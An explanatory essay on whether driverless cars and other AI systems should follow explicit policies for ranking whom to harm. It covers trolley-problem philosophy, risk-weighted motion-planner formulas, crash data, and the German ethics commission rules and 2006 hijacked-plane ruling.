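# Should AI systems be given explicit policies for ranking whom to harm?

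## What does it mean for a machine to rank whom to harm?

A machine operating without a person at the controls can face a situation where every available action will hurt someone, and its action then determines who gets hurt. Since the mid-2010s, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued, mostly about driverless cars, over whether a written rule should govern such situations. A *harm-ranking policy* is a rule of this kind, fixed in advance, that orders people or groups by who is to bear harm when no available action spares everyone.

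Suppose a driverless car is on a city street when someone steps into its lane from between two parked vans, too close for the car to stop in time. Two other people are standing in the road just beside the lane. The car can only brake in a straight line and hit the first person, or brake while steering aside and hit the other two.

An *unavoidable-harm situation* is one in which every available action harms, or seriously endangers, someone. The danger matters as much as the harm. *The New Trolley Problem*, by the philosopher Fiona Woollard, describes these as cases where a crash is unavoidable and every possible crash risks harm. Rebecca Davnall's *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) points out that most car accidents kill nobody, and that a small change of speed or angle can change the injuries a great deal. For Davnall, a crash is unavoidable when the brakes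 work but the people are inside the car's stopping distance. She thinks these cases leave little to decide, because a swerve sharp enough to miss someone that close may make the car lose its grip on the road, so braking in a straight line is less risky. Her argument covers single-vehicle crashes and depends on how little a car can know about its surroundings. If she is right, cars face far fewer dilemmas than philosophers have written about, but the question would remain for machines that don't rely on tyre grip.

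### Five things a ranking could use

In the case as described, a ranking can use only the number of people. A *number-based rule* prefers fewer deaths or injuries and ignores who the people are. Under this rule, the car stays in its lane and hits the one person. A car whose only rule is "brake hard and don't steer" would do the same, so we would need a more detailed case to distinguish a car that counts people from one that just brakes.

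Suppose the two people are further up the road, so the car would have lost most of its speed by the time it reached them. The choice is now between one probable death and two broken legs. A rule that ranks by severity of injury would send the car towards the two people. For the rule to cover other cases, somebody must also decide how many broken legs, if any, would outweigh one probable death.

Role is a messier basis for ranking, since a person can be related to the danger in several ways. Suppose a rule puts the burden on whoever created the danger. If the person in the lane ran out against a red light and the two people in the car's other path are bystanders, the car stays straight. If those two shoved the person into the road, the car swerves, even though it then hits two people instead of one. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) describes a similar case, in which five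 men in the path of a runaway trolley look like workmen but are Mafia members who tied a sixth man to the other track, hoping that someone would turn the trolley onto him. She took that to be a reason to let it hit the five.

Passengers further complicate ranking by role. If the car is carrying someone and there is a wall on the far side of the street, the car has a third option, which is to hit the wall. A rule that favours passengers would exclude that option. Antti Kauppinen, whose view Woollard discusses, argues that people who use driverless cars are responsible for bringing the risk onto the road, so the cars should shift danger from outsiders to their users. Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but doubts that it works so simply. Ranking by role is therefore incomplete as a policy until someone decides which roles count and in whose favour.

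Physical vulnerability is how badly a given impact would hurt a particular person. If the person in the lane is frail and the two others are healthy adults, an impact that would kill the frail person might only bruise the two adults, so a rule that protects the vulnerable makes the car swerve. Vulnerability overlaps with severity, because frailty helps predict how bad the injury will be. But the two bases can lead to different choices, because a rule might give frail people extra protection even when the expected injuries are equal. A rule that only minimises injury also has the odd side effect of steering cars towards cyclists who wear helmets.

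Finally, a *trait-based ranking* uses personal traits such as age, sex, health and nationality. The standard example comes from the philosopher Patrick Lin, and Davnall reproduces it. A car can swerve left into an eight-year-old girl or right into an eighty-year-old grandmother, and if it does neither, it kills both. If the opening case had an eight-year-old in the lane and two eighty-year-olds beside the lane, a rule that favours the young would make the car swerve and kill two people instead of one.

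A ranking can use age as evidence of how fragile a person's bones are, which makes it a measure of vulnerability, or as a basis for judging whose life has more claim to go on. The sensor reading would be the same in both cases, and the software might store it in the same variable. Anyone who wants to forbid trait-based ranking has to decide whether the ban covers both uses. Davnall doubts that cars will reliably make such distinctions, and thinks that designing them to try would add more risk than it removed.

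### Written rules, unwritten ones, and one-off choices

A ranking is *explicit* if someone wrote it down as a rule. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a small working example. Their robot predicts the outcome of five possible actions, scores each one and carries out the best, provided the scores differ enough. A single line of the program makes the score depend only on the outcome for the human beside the robot, so anyone who can read the code can see whose outcome counts.

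A ranking is *implicit* if weights, training or defaults produce it without anybody having written it as a ranking. Engineers might program a car with a large penalty for leaving its lane, purely to keep the ride stable. In the opening case, that penalty makes the car hit the person ahead, although nobody chose that person as the victim. If the one and the two swapped places, the car might hit the two.

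A policy also differs from a single decision. A human driver in the opening case has perhaps a second to react, and courts make allowances for that. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that designers have no such excuse, and Davnall develops the point. Designers decide what the car should do before the first one leaves the factory, and their decision applies to every car of that design. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, draw the same contrast for ordinary traffic, where human drivers improvise case by case but automated vehicles have to encode the trade-off for the whole fleet.

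A driver who swerves away from a child and into a pensioner does something terrible, but only a fleet programmed to do this makes the streets more dangerous for pensioners. On the other hand, people can debate a policy before anyone knows who the victims will be, which they can't do with a driver's reflex. Frances Kamm, a philosopher who has written at length on when killing is permissible, raised an early version of this problem in 1996. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes the ambulance she imagined, whose makers must program it either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if that means running into pedestrians, or never to do so. Kamm asked whether anything could justify the "always" setting.

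### Harming, failing to rescue, and the trolley problem

In Kamm's ambulance case, running someone over is different from failing to get a patient to hospital in time, even if each ends in one death. This distinction is hard to see in the opening case.

The modern argument began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot compared two people who must each choose between one death and five. The driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where there is one. A judge can save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer but are appalled by the judge. An older Catholic doctrine explains the difference by whether the death is intended or merely foreseen. Foot once found this convincing but came to prefer another explanation,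 that we have a *negative duty* not to injure people and a *positive duty* to aid them, and the negative duty is in general stricter. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one man to aid others.

Foot also described a doctor who has one large dose of a scarce drug. It could save one patient who needs all of it, or five who need a fifth each. The doctor is choosing whom to aid, and Foot thought he should save the five. It doesn't follow that the doctor may kill a healthy person to make a serum that would save five others.

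Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, gave the puzzle its name, and in a 1985 paper she challenged Foot's answer by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. The bystander kills one person if he throws the switch, but only lets five die if he does nothing. Foot's distinction seems to forbid throwing it, yet Thomson judged that he may. She argued that he redirects an existing threat from five people to one, by means that do not in themselves violate that person's rights. A surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor for his organs does not do this. Thomson later denied that the bystander may turn the trolley, as Lillehammer notes in his introduction to *The Trolley Problem*. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution in fifty years, so anyone should hesitate before writing one into software.

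The car in the opening case resembles Foot's driver. It will run into someone whichever way it goes, so both options involve harming someone rather than failing to rescue them. The distinction does matter in a case from Geoff Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, in which a motorcyclist skids towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car nearby can brake and let the crowd die, or save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard argues that morality limits how far a human driver must use her own body and property to help strangers, but an empty car makes no sacrifice, and its programmers do no more work to write one response than the other. So if ramming the motorcyclist were permissible at all, a question Woollard sets aside, a regulator might reasonably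 require it of an empty car.

That argument removes one familiar reason for letting a machine stand by, but it does not change the ban on harming. Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, with a pedestrian trapped ahead. The car must stop, even though the passenger will then die, and the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm while stopping only allows it. Some philosophers hold that a machine is not an agent, so strictly speaking it no more "does" things than an earthquake does. Woollard replies that we already treat a skidding car as an extension of its driver, and that society can settle by convention how to treat a car without one. I find this more persuasive for the pedestrian than for the motorcyclist, where there is no settled practice to extend.

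Two families of moral views underlie these cases. A *consequentialist* holds that outcomes alone determine whether an act is right, so killing one person to save five is right whenever the overall outcome is better. A *deontologist*, or nonconsequentialist, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good. Kamm says in a Tanner Lecture that nonconsequentialists can still accept that consequences matter to some extent.

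Neither family of moral theories implies a single view on ranking. A consequentialist who counts lives would rank by numbers, one who counts remaining years of life would rank by age, and one who expects people to abuse any such rule may want no rule. Foot denied that the size of the evil must always be our guide, but she still held that the driver of a runaway tram should steer towards one person rather than five.

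Heather Roff argues in Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* that the trolley problem distracts from how autonomous cars actually work. Keeling's definition of a trolley case illustrates her point, since it gives the vehicle exactly two actions and knowledge of what each will bring about, which no real car has. According to Woollard, Keeling's defence is that such cases can still help identify which features matter morally, even if no car ever meets one. That seems right, but identifying a morally relevant feature doesn't determine how much weight a program should give it.

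### Where the question arises, and three answers

Cars get most of the attention, but Vanderelst and Winfield note that medical and military robots might face similar choices. A rule that looks acceptable for handing out a drug may look monstrous in a weapon. Medical allocation is Foot's scarce drug case on a larger scale, where the people at the bottom of the list are left without rescue but not attacked. Weapons are built to harm, and Suryana and colleagues describe the worry that a system without meaningful human control might strike civilians instead of combatants. Language models, the software behind chatbots, usually injure no one directly, but they answer people who ask whom to save, and they increasingly act through other software.

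One answer is to ban every ranking. John Harris comes close to this in his attack on the Moral Machine, a huge online survey about whom driverless cars should hit. As Nyholm reads him, Harris objects to machines that "target" some people rather than others, and so in effect condemn them to death. He also objects to settling such matters by gut reactions to cartoons instead of slow legal and moral deliberation. Only the objection to targeting supports a complete ban, because slow deliberation could end in a written rule.

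A narrower answer bans ranking people by their traits but leaves other grounds open, which is roughly the position of the German rules on automated driving. Elizabeth Anscombe argued for something similar in her 1967 reply to Foot. In her view, a doctor who gives one patient a whole dose that could have saved five others wrongs nobody, because none of the five could claim to be owed the drug. Saving more people is a good reason for a choice, but not a compulsory one. But a rescuer who chooses the rich over the poor out of contempt for the poor acts badly, whatever the numbers. Anscombe was writing about rescue, so applying her view to a car that hits people needs a further argument.

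The most permissive of the three answers allows a public ranking that is written down, open to challenge, and limited to factors such as the number of people and the severity of their injuries. Davnall mentions a plausible argument that it is in itself irresponsible to release driverless cars without exhaustive debate and firm conclusions about these choices. Supporters of a public ranking can also point to the car with the costly lane change, which determined who got hurt without anyone having to defend the result. Banning all rankings achieves much less if machines without a written rule rank people anyway.

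## Do driving systems already rank people when nobody has written a ranking?

A driverless car chooses a path several times a second, almost always when nobody is about to get hurt. The part of the software that chooses is the *motion planner*. In a common design, the planner generates a batch of candidate *trajectories*, each of which is a path together with the car's speed at every point on it. It predicts where the other road users will go over the next few seconds and uses this to estimate how likely the car is to hit each of them on each trajectory. Some planners also estimate how badly a collision would hurt the people in it. The planner then scores every trajectory with a *cost function*, a formula that assigns penalties for things the engineers want less of, such as delay, jerky movement and danger, multiplies each penalty by a weight, and adds up the results. The car follows the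 lowest-scoring trajectory for a fraction of a second, and then the planner starts again.

Engineers can set how a car distributes danger without asking who should get hurt. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car whose route-planning formula has four terms: path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and compliance with traffic rules. Suppose such a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, and has to cross the line to leave a wide gap as it passes. If the weight on traffic rules is large and the weight on clearance is small, the car stays on its own side and passes close to the cyclist. If the weights are reversed, it crosses the line and shifts some of the danger to people in the oncoming lane. Neither weight refers to cyclists,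 but whoever sets them determines how much of the danger of overtaking falls on the cyclist.

The same is true of any weights, including a weight of zero. A planner that ignores injury treats a small chance of clipping a bus the same as an equal chance of hitting a child, and that also distributes risk. Whenever two trajectories endanger different people, choosing the one with the lower score puts someone's safety first. This is an implicit ranking, though only in a thin sense, because the formula orders trajectories rather than people, and the same cyclist's safety might be favored on one street but not on the next.

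### A planner with the trade-offs written down

A research group in Munich tried to choose this distribution deliberately. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp start from the *risk* to each person, meaning the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to them. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and the uncertainty around it, and the planner uses this to calculate collision probabilities.

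Harm runs from 0, a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, the worst possible. The planner first calculates how abruptly the crash would change a person's speed:

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,u$$

Here *m* is the mass of each party and *u* is their speed relative to each other, which depends on how fast each is going and on the angle between their directions. The fraction in front does most of the moral work. If a 1,500 kg car at 36 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula converts this change into harm:

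$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{area}}}$$

The constants come from American crash records, and the result corresponds to the probability of serious injury. One constant depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The set of constants used for people inside vehicles differs from the set used for pedestrians and cyclists.

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age, gender and quality of life out of their harm formula, partly to comply with what ethics committees and the law in many countries require. They also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. The formula accounts for whether a person is protected by a vehicle, but not for how easily their bones break. A frail pedestrian and an athlete therefore get the same harm estimate in the same collision, and the estimate will be too low for the frail one. Leaving a trait out of the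 formula prevents deliberate ranking by that trait, but the trait can still affect who ends up badly hurt.

Each trajectory lasts several seconds, and the chance of hitting a particular cyclist at one moment is not independent of the chance a moment later. The planner therefore multiplies probability by harm at each moment and uses the highest result as each person's single risk number for that trajectory. Three terms then combine these numbers in different ways.

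The *Bayes* term is the average risk across all *n* road users, so it favours the trajectory with the least risk overall:

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$$

The *equality* term is the average gap between any two people's risks:

$$J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|$$

The *maximin* term, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to John Rawls's theory of justice, looks only at the worst harm that anyone might suffer and ignores how likely it is:

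$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ is at least 1. Since harm lies between 0 and 1, a larger exponent shrinks the term. The exponent is included because a planner that ignored probability completely would give too much weight to very unlikely disasters.

Each term would make a strange rule by itself. The Bayes term would allow a very high risk to one person if that lowered the average. The equality term can favor a trajectory that is more dangerous for everybody, provided the danger is equal. The maximin term ignores how many people are at risk, so it would favor threatening ten people with a harm of 0.5 each over threatening one person with a harm of 0.6. Geisslinger and colleagues agree that no single principle is enough, so they add the terms together, which means somebody has to choose the weights.

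### Three ways past a cyclist

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on them. A car with one passenger has three trajectories left, each with different risks to the passenger and a nearby cyclist. On trajectory A, the cyclist faces a 0.10 probability of being hit, with a harm of 0.6, and the passenger faces a 0.10 probability of a harm of 0.1. Trajectory B misses the cyclist but exposes the passenger to a 0.20 probability of a harm of 0.4. On trajectory C, the cyclist faces a 0.08 probability of a harm of 0.5, and the passenger faces a 0.10 probability of the same harm.

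| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk | Gap between risks | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.01 | **0.07** | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.4** |
| C | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | **0.01** | 0.5 |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses A, one that minimises the worst harm chooses B, and one that makes the risks as equal as possible chooses C. The cyclist's risk is 0.06, zero or 0.04, depending on which principle the engineers preferred. The software has no information about either person except that one is on a bicycle and the other is in a car.

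Combining the principles doesn't remove the choice. If the three terms get equal weights and γ is 2, B has the lowest score, at 0.280 against 0.305 for C. If γ is 3, C has the lowest score, at 0.180 against 0.184 for B. An engineer could raise γ simply to correct overly cautious driving, and that would move part of the danger from the passenger to the cyclist.

The example also shows how hard it is to infer a motive from behaviour. A planner that minimises only its own passenger's risk also chooses A, because that risk is just 0.01 there. Someone watching the car pass close to the cyclist couldn't tell whether its makers wanted to protect customers or to minimise risk for everyone.

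Geisslinger and colleagues add a fourth term for responsibility. It discounts a person's risk in the Bayes term by a fraction between 0 and 1, but in practice never by the whole amount, so the planner always gives some weight to the person's safety. There are three grounds for a discount. The first is breaking a traffic rule, which the planner checks by computing the area each person could lawfully reach and seeing whether the collision would happen outside it. The second is being in a motor vehicle. Drivers and passengers get a small discount whatever they do, because motor vehicles bring most of the danger onto the road. The third is room for manoeuvre, as when the car behind is responsible for a rear-end crash.

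These discounts come much closer to an open ranking by role. In the example, taking a fifth off the passenger's risk changes the totals to 0.068 for A and 0.064 for B, so a planner that minimises total risk now protects the cyclist. The case for the discount rests partly on Kauppinen's argument about responsibility for risk and partly on the concern that pedestrians might otherwise step in front of driverless cars, knowing the cars will stop. But the planner can't detect why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues concede Kauppinen's point that a person who runs into the road carelessly differs from one who is running for his life, though their software would treat both the same.

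The planner also has a cap on risk, the *maximum acceptable risk*. It sorts trajectories into four levels of validity before scoring them, and it may use one that exceeds the cap only when nothing better exists. A car stuck behind a cyclist would stay there if overtaking exceeded the cap. In the example, a cap of 0.055 on any one person's risk would exclude A and B, leaving C, the trajectory with the highest total. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the cap or the weights. They want both to be set by social consensus, and they compare the cap to a speed limit, which already accepts some risk in exchange for mobility without stating how much.

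When valid trajectories exist, the planner scores each one by adding penalties for discomfort and travel time to the penalty for risk. When none exist, it counts only risk. So a smooth ride can outweigh a small increase in someone's risk in ordinary traffic, but not in an emergency.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others the researchers had designed to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left the responsibility term out of the ethical planner for these tests because the simulated road users followed fixed scripts and did not react to the car. The three remaining principles had equal weight.

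Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group. Both planners that took account of risk lowered it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner raised the car's own risk slightly but greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the car's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the most risk because they get hurt more in a collision.

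In the simulated crashes, however, the ethical and selfish planners did about the same total harm to other road users. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They may be right, but then the best evidence for the ethical planner is that it reduced its own estimates of risk. The results are also less certain because the simulated road users followed scripts, while real cyclists and drivers respond to a car that gives them more room.

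In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) modified this planner and ran both versions on 2,000 scenes from the same collection. They improved the network that predicts other people's movements and added another term for total risk. The new version completed 78% of the scenes, up from 71%, and total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16. But harm to pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle around them rose from 3.11 to 3.45.

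The rise is small, and because two things changed at once, nobody can be sure which caused it. Wei and Wang suspect the weight on their new term. If they are right, a change that any engineer would call an improvement left the most exposed people slightly worse off. Harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting those figures from the third-party total, fell by more than a third. The total alone would not have shown the loss, which is visible only because Wei and Wang also reported harm by group.

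### Learned weights and strict orders

One later approach to planning uses *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a system called EthicAR on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from American cities. It earns rewards for driving well but must keep a running total of ethical cost below a limit. The ethical cost uses the harm formula and the Bayes, equality and maximin terms from the Munich planner.

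The ordinary rewards also contain a ranking. The system gains 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Before any ethical cost is added, then, hitting a pedestrian carries the same penalty as running off the road, and hitting a car full of people carries a smaller one. Li and Okhrin give no moral defence of these numbers, which look like ordinary tuning, but a system trained on these rewards alone would learn whom to avoid only from them.

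Li and Okhrin tested the system on 75 scenes that were not used in its training. At the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 with the ethical cost and 0.099 with a selfish version, compared with 0.398 for a planner trained on the ordinary rewards alone. The car's own risk was also lower with the ethical cost (0.029) than with the selfish version (0.041), although at the loosest limit the selfish version protected the car slightly better. Results varied widely around these averages, but the pattern suggests that in everyday traffic a car mostly protects itself and other people in the same ways, such as keeping its distance and braking early.

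The results from simpler versions of the system are more troubling. Li and Okhrin trained two of them on the same ethical formula, one without the network's memory of recent events and one without the training method that replays rare dangerous moments more often. When these versions came up behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic, they made risky attempts to overtake, much like the planner with no ethical cost. Only the full system stayed back. At the strictest limit, the version without memory put more risk on others in ethical mode than in selfish mode, 0.213 against 0.158. With reinforcement learning, then, somebody has to test the trained system to find out how the car treats people, because reading the formula is not enough.

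Li and Okhrin also describe a *lexicographic* planner by another group. The name refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. This planner ranks road users by priority and reduces the collision risk for the highest group before it considers the next. In the example above, a strict order with cyclists first picks B, and would still pick B if the passenger's risk there were ten times higher. An order with passengers first picks A. Unlike a weighted sum, a strict order doesn't let a large reduction in one person's risk outweigh a small increase in risk to someone ranked higher. This is the most explicit design here because it alone starts from a list of who comes first, which has the advantage that a regulator could read it quickly.

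Suryana and colleagues supplement the weighted sum with separate checks. While the car drives, their software separately scores, from 0 to 1, how acceptable the car's behaviour is to a cyclist, to the car's driver and to a policymaker. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes too close or follows closely for too long. The driver's score falls as the car spends longer stuck behind the bicycle, and the policymaker's falls when the car crosses the centre line. If any score drops below its threshold, the planner has to find a new trajectory. Setting the thresholds still requires a judgement about how much each party should put up with. But the separate scores let an engineer see whose interest the car neglected, which a single total would conceal.

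### Do real dilemmas ever happen?

Many people who work on driverless cars think the discussion rests on a situation that hardly ever occurs. Nyholm and Smids argue that trolley cases misdescribe driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that real outcomes are uncertain and that a driving situation develops continuously instead of presenting two options at one instant. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich used the title of a 2018 paper to tell his colleagues to "never mind the trolley" and look at mundane situations. In 2021, De Freitas and colleagues proposed replacing driverless dilemmas with practical tests of common sense. David Twohig, an expert who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, makes the boldest claim. In *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, published by the French motoring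 site Caradisiac in August 2026, he calls the trolley problem a myth because, he says, a driverless car could in theory never get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident.

There is a good argument for this. A real dilemma requires several conditions at once. The car must be too close to stop but still have enough grip to swerve, though Davnall doubts it would have that grip. It must also predict fairly accurately what each choice would do. Cautious driving prevents most of these cases. Engineers with limited time will probably save more lives by improving brakes and sensors than by refining a rule for the cases that remain.

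Twohig's claim goes further than this, and it can't be right as a general statement. A car can't prevent an accident that someone else causes by running a red light at speed or rear-ending it. Caution also has limits, because a car that refused all risk would never move. Geisslinger and colleagues mention that roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

The main reply to the objection, though, is that dilemmas are rare but their rarity doesn't matter much. Chen and colleagues attribute this reply to Patrick Lin, who argued that choices about how hard to brake, how much distance to keep and how to drive around cyclists are already moral choices about who faces what risk. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, a European Commission expert group similarly treated dilemmas as the extreme case of managing risk.

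Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car always passes cyclists twenty centimetres closer than it otherwise would, to keep away from oncoming lorries, and that this raises the chance of hitting the cyclist by one in ten million each time. No single pass looks like a dilemma, but over a hundred million passes, a fleet with this setting would have about ten more collisions with cyclists and perhaps fewer with lorries. The engineers who choose the setting have chosen between two groups of people as surely as if they had programmed a car to swerve into one group to avoid the other.

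This reply works better for some everyday choices than for others. Suryana and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a crossing where it can't see well. It can slow down to protect pedestrians or keep up its speed for the sake of traffic flow. The choice is between safety and time, so the car doesn't have to endanger one person to protect another. The same is true of a situation they put to 18 experts on automated driving. A car whose passenger has to be on time for an important meeting comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line and an empty oncoming lane. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rule. A planner has to rank people only when making one person safer puts another in more danger, as when it overtakes into oncoming traffic or brakes hard for a pedestrian with a lorry close behind. Everyday driving therefore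 contains fewer ranking decisions than Lin's reply suggests, though many more than the objectors allow.

### What robotaxi crash records reveal

Waymo publishes the best data on how such planners perform on real streets. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% lower than that human baseline, with reductions of 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

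Waymo collected and analysed these figures itself, but outside researchers also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American safety organisation, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, its researchers found 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. There were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

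The figures support the view that dilemmas are rare. Waymo's rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if all three crashes had involved dilemmas, there would have been one such dilemma in every 90 million miles. The count may exclude a few crashes for which Waymo had not yet obtained a police report, and it excludes any dilemma that ended in minor injuries or a near miss.

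Choices that almost never arise for one car could still arise every couple of weeks across a country. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and cars with Waymo's record would have about 35,000 serious crashes over that distance. If one in a thousand involved a real choice between victims, there would be about 35 such choices a year. The "one in a thousand" is a guess, and three crashes are a weak basis for any projection, particularly since Waymo's comparison covers city streets but not motorways.

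Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, so they now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, whose lead author is Eric Teoh, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A planner can do much more to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead than to avoid being hit from behind. Every group that Waymo reports on separately has become safer, so there is no sign that the company made its passengers safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding crashes, and very little of it could come from deciding who gets hit.

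These records can't show whether the planner favours anyone when interests do conflict. Waymo says it counts each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so a crash that seriously injures one pedestrian looks the same as one that seriously injures three passengers. It doesn't publish information about fault. In its explanation of the data up to December 2025, it said it had not yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately. A swerve that saved a cyclist and hurt nobody doesn't appear at all. To find out whom a planner favours, an investigator would need the trajectories it rejected and the score it gave each one. Waymo's public files, which cover crashes and miles, don't include these.

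## What do German and European rules forbid, and what do they leave open?

Since 2021, German law has limited which facts about people may affect the weights in a driverless car's planner, and European Union law has done so since 2022. The German limits began as recommendations in a June 2017 report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the federal transport minister had asked for ethical guidelines on driverless cars.

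### The commission and its rules

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the panel. The other 13 members included a former federal public prosecutor, a member of Bavaria's constitutional court, a professor of business ethics and an auxiliary bishop. Senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen also sat on the panel, as did the heads of the motoring club ADAC and the national consumer federation. No member specifically represented pedestrians or cyclists, although the panel had to decide how cars should treat them. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the working group on unavoidable harm.

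Four of the commission's 20 rules bear directly on who gets hurt. Under rule 5, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise, for instance by keeping the cars to places they can handle and by improving sensors, brakes and roads. If a hazard remains despite these measures, rule 7 requires the car to accept damage to property or animals if that spares people from injury.

Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission thought no one could standardise these choices, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question, because they depend too much on the situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it.

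The four sentences of Rule 9 are hard to reconcile. The commission strictly prohibited any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited *offsetting*, its word for weighing some victims' lives against others'. It then added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

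Rule 7 is also a ranking, but of kinds of loss rather than people. The commission admitted in section 1.4 of its report that even this simple order sometimes gives the wrong result. A car that hits property to spare a pedestrian might rupture a road tanker or bring down a city's power grid, which could hurt more people. To apply the principle properly, the car would have to predict those injuries too. The commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases.

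That is a sensible way to defend an imperfect rule, and someone could defend a rule about numbers of victims the same way. The commission was much more hesitant about that kind of rule, largely because of a court case about aircraft.

### Shooting down a hijacked plane

Section 14(3) of Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) that the provision was incompatible with the Basic Law, the German constitution, so far as it affected innocent people on board. The court relied on Article 2(2), which protects life, together with Article 1(1), which makes human dignity inviolable.

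The judges started from the principle that the state may not turn a person into a "mere object". Passengers and crew on a hijacked plane have no control over what happens to them, and the hijackers are already treating them as objects. If the state shoots the plane down, it treats them as objects too, because it kills them as a means of saving others and decides by itself whether they live. The judges concluded that no statute may authorise this. Their argument doesn't depend on how many people on the ground are at risk.

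Some people had argued that anyone who boards a plane consents to its being shot down if hijackers seize it. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others had argued that the passengers were going to die anyway. The judges answered that the constitution protects a life equally however long it will last, and that people on the ground can seldom be sure who will die. They also rejected the idea that the passengers had become part of the weapon. They said the state has a duty to protect the people below, but may use only constitutional means to do so.

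The judges left partly open the argument that citizens might have to give up their lives to save the state from destruction. They did not need to decide whether any such duty exists, because the hijackings covered by the Act did not threaten the state's existence.

The judges also cited uncertainty. A pilots' association had told the court that interceptors can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain a matter of speculation until the end. A minister would have to give the order within minutes, on suspicion. But the ruling did not depend on this uncertainty, and better information would not have changed the result.

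The court held, however, that the state may shoot down a plane carrying only the attackers without violating anyone's dignity. The attackers chose their course and can abandon it at any time, so holding them to the consequences treats them as responsible subjects. The constitution therefore allows the state to distinguish between people by their role, at least in this extreme case. Section 14(3) was still void because, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the federal parliament had no power to pass such a rule.

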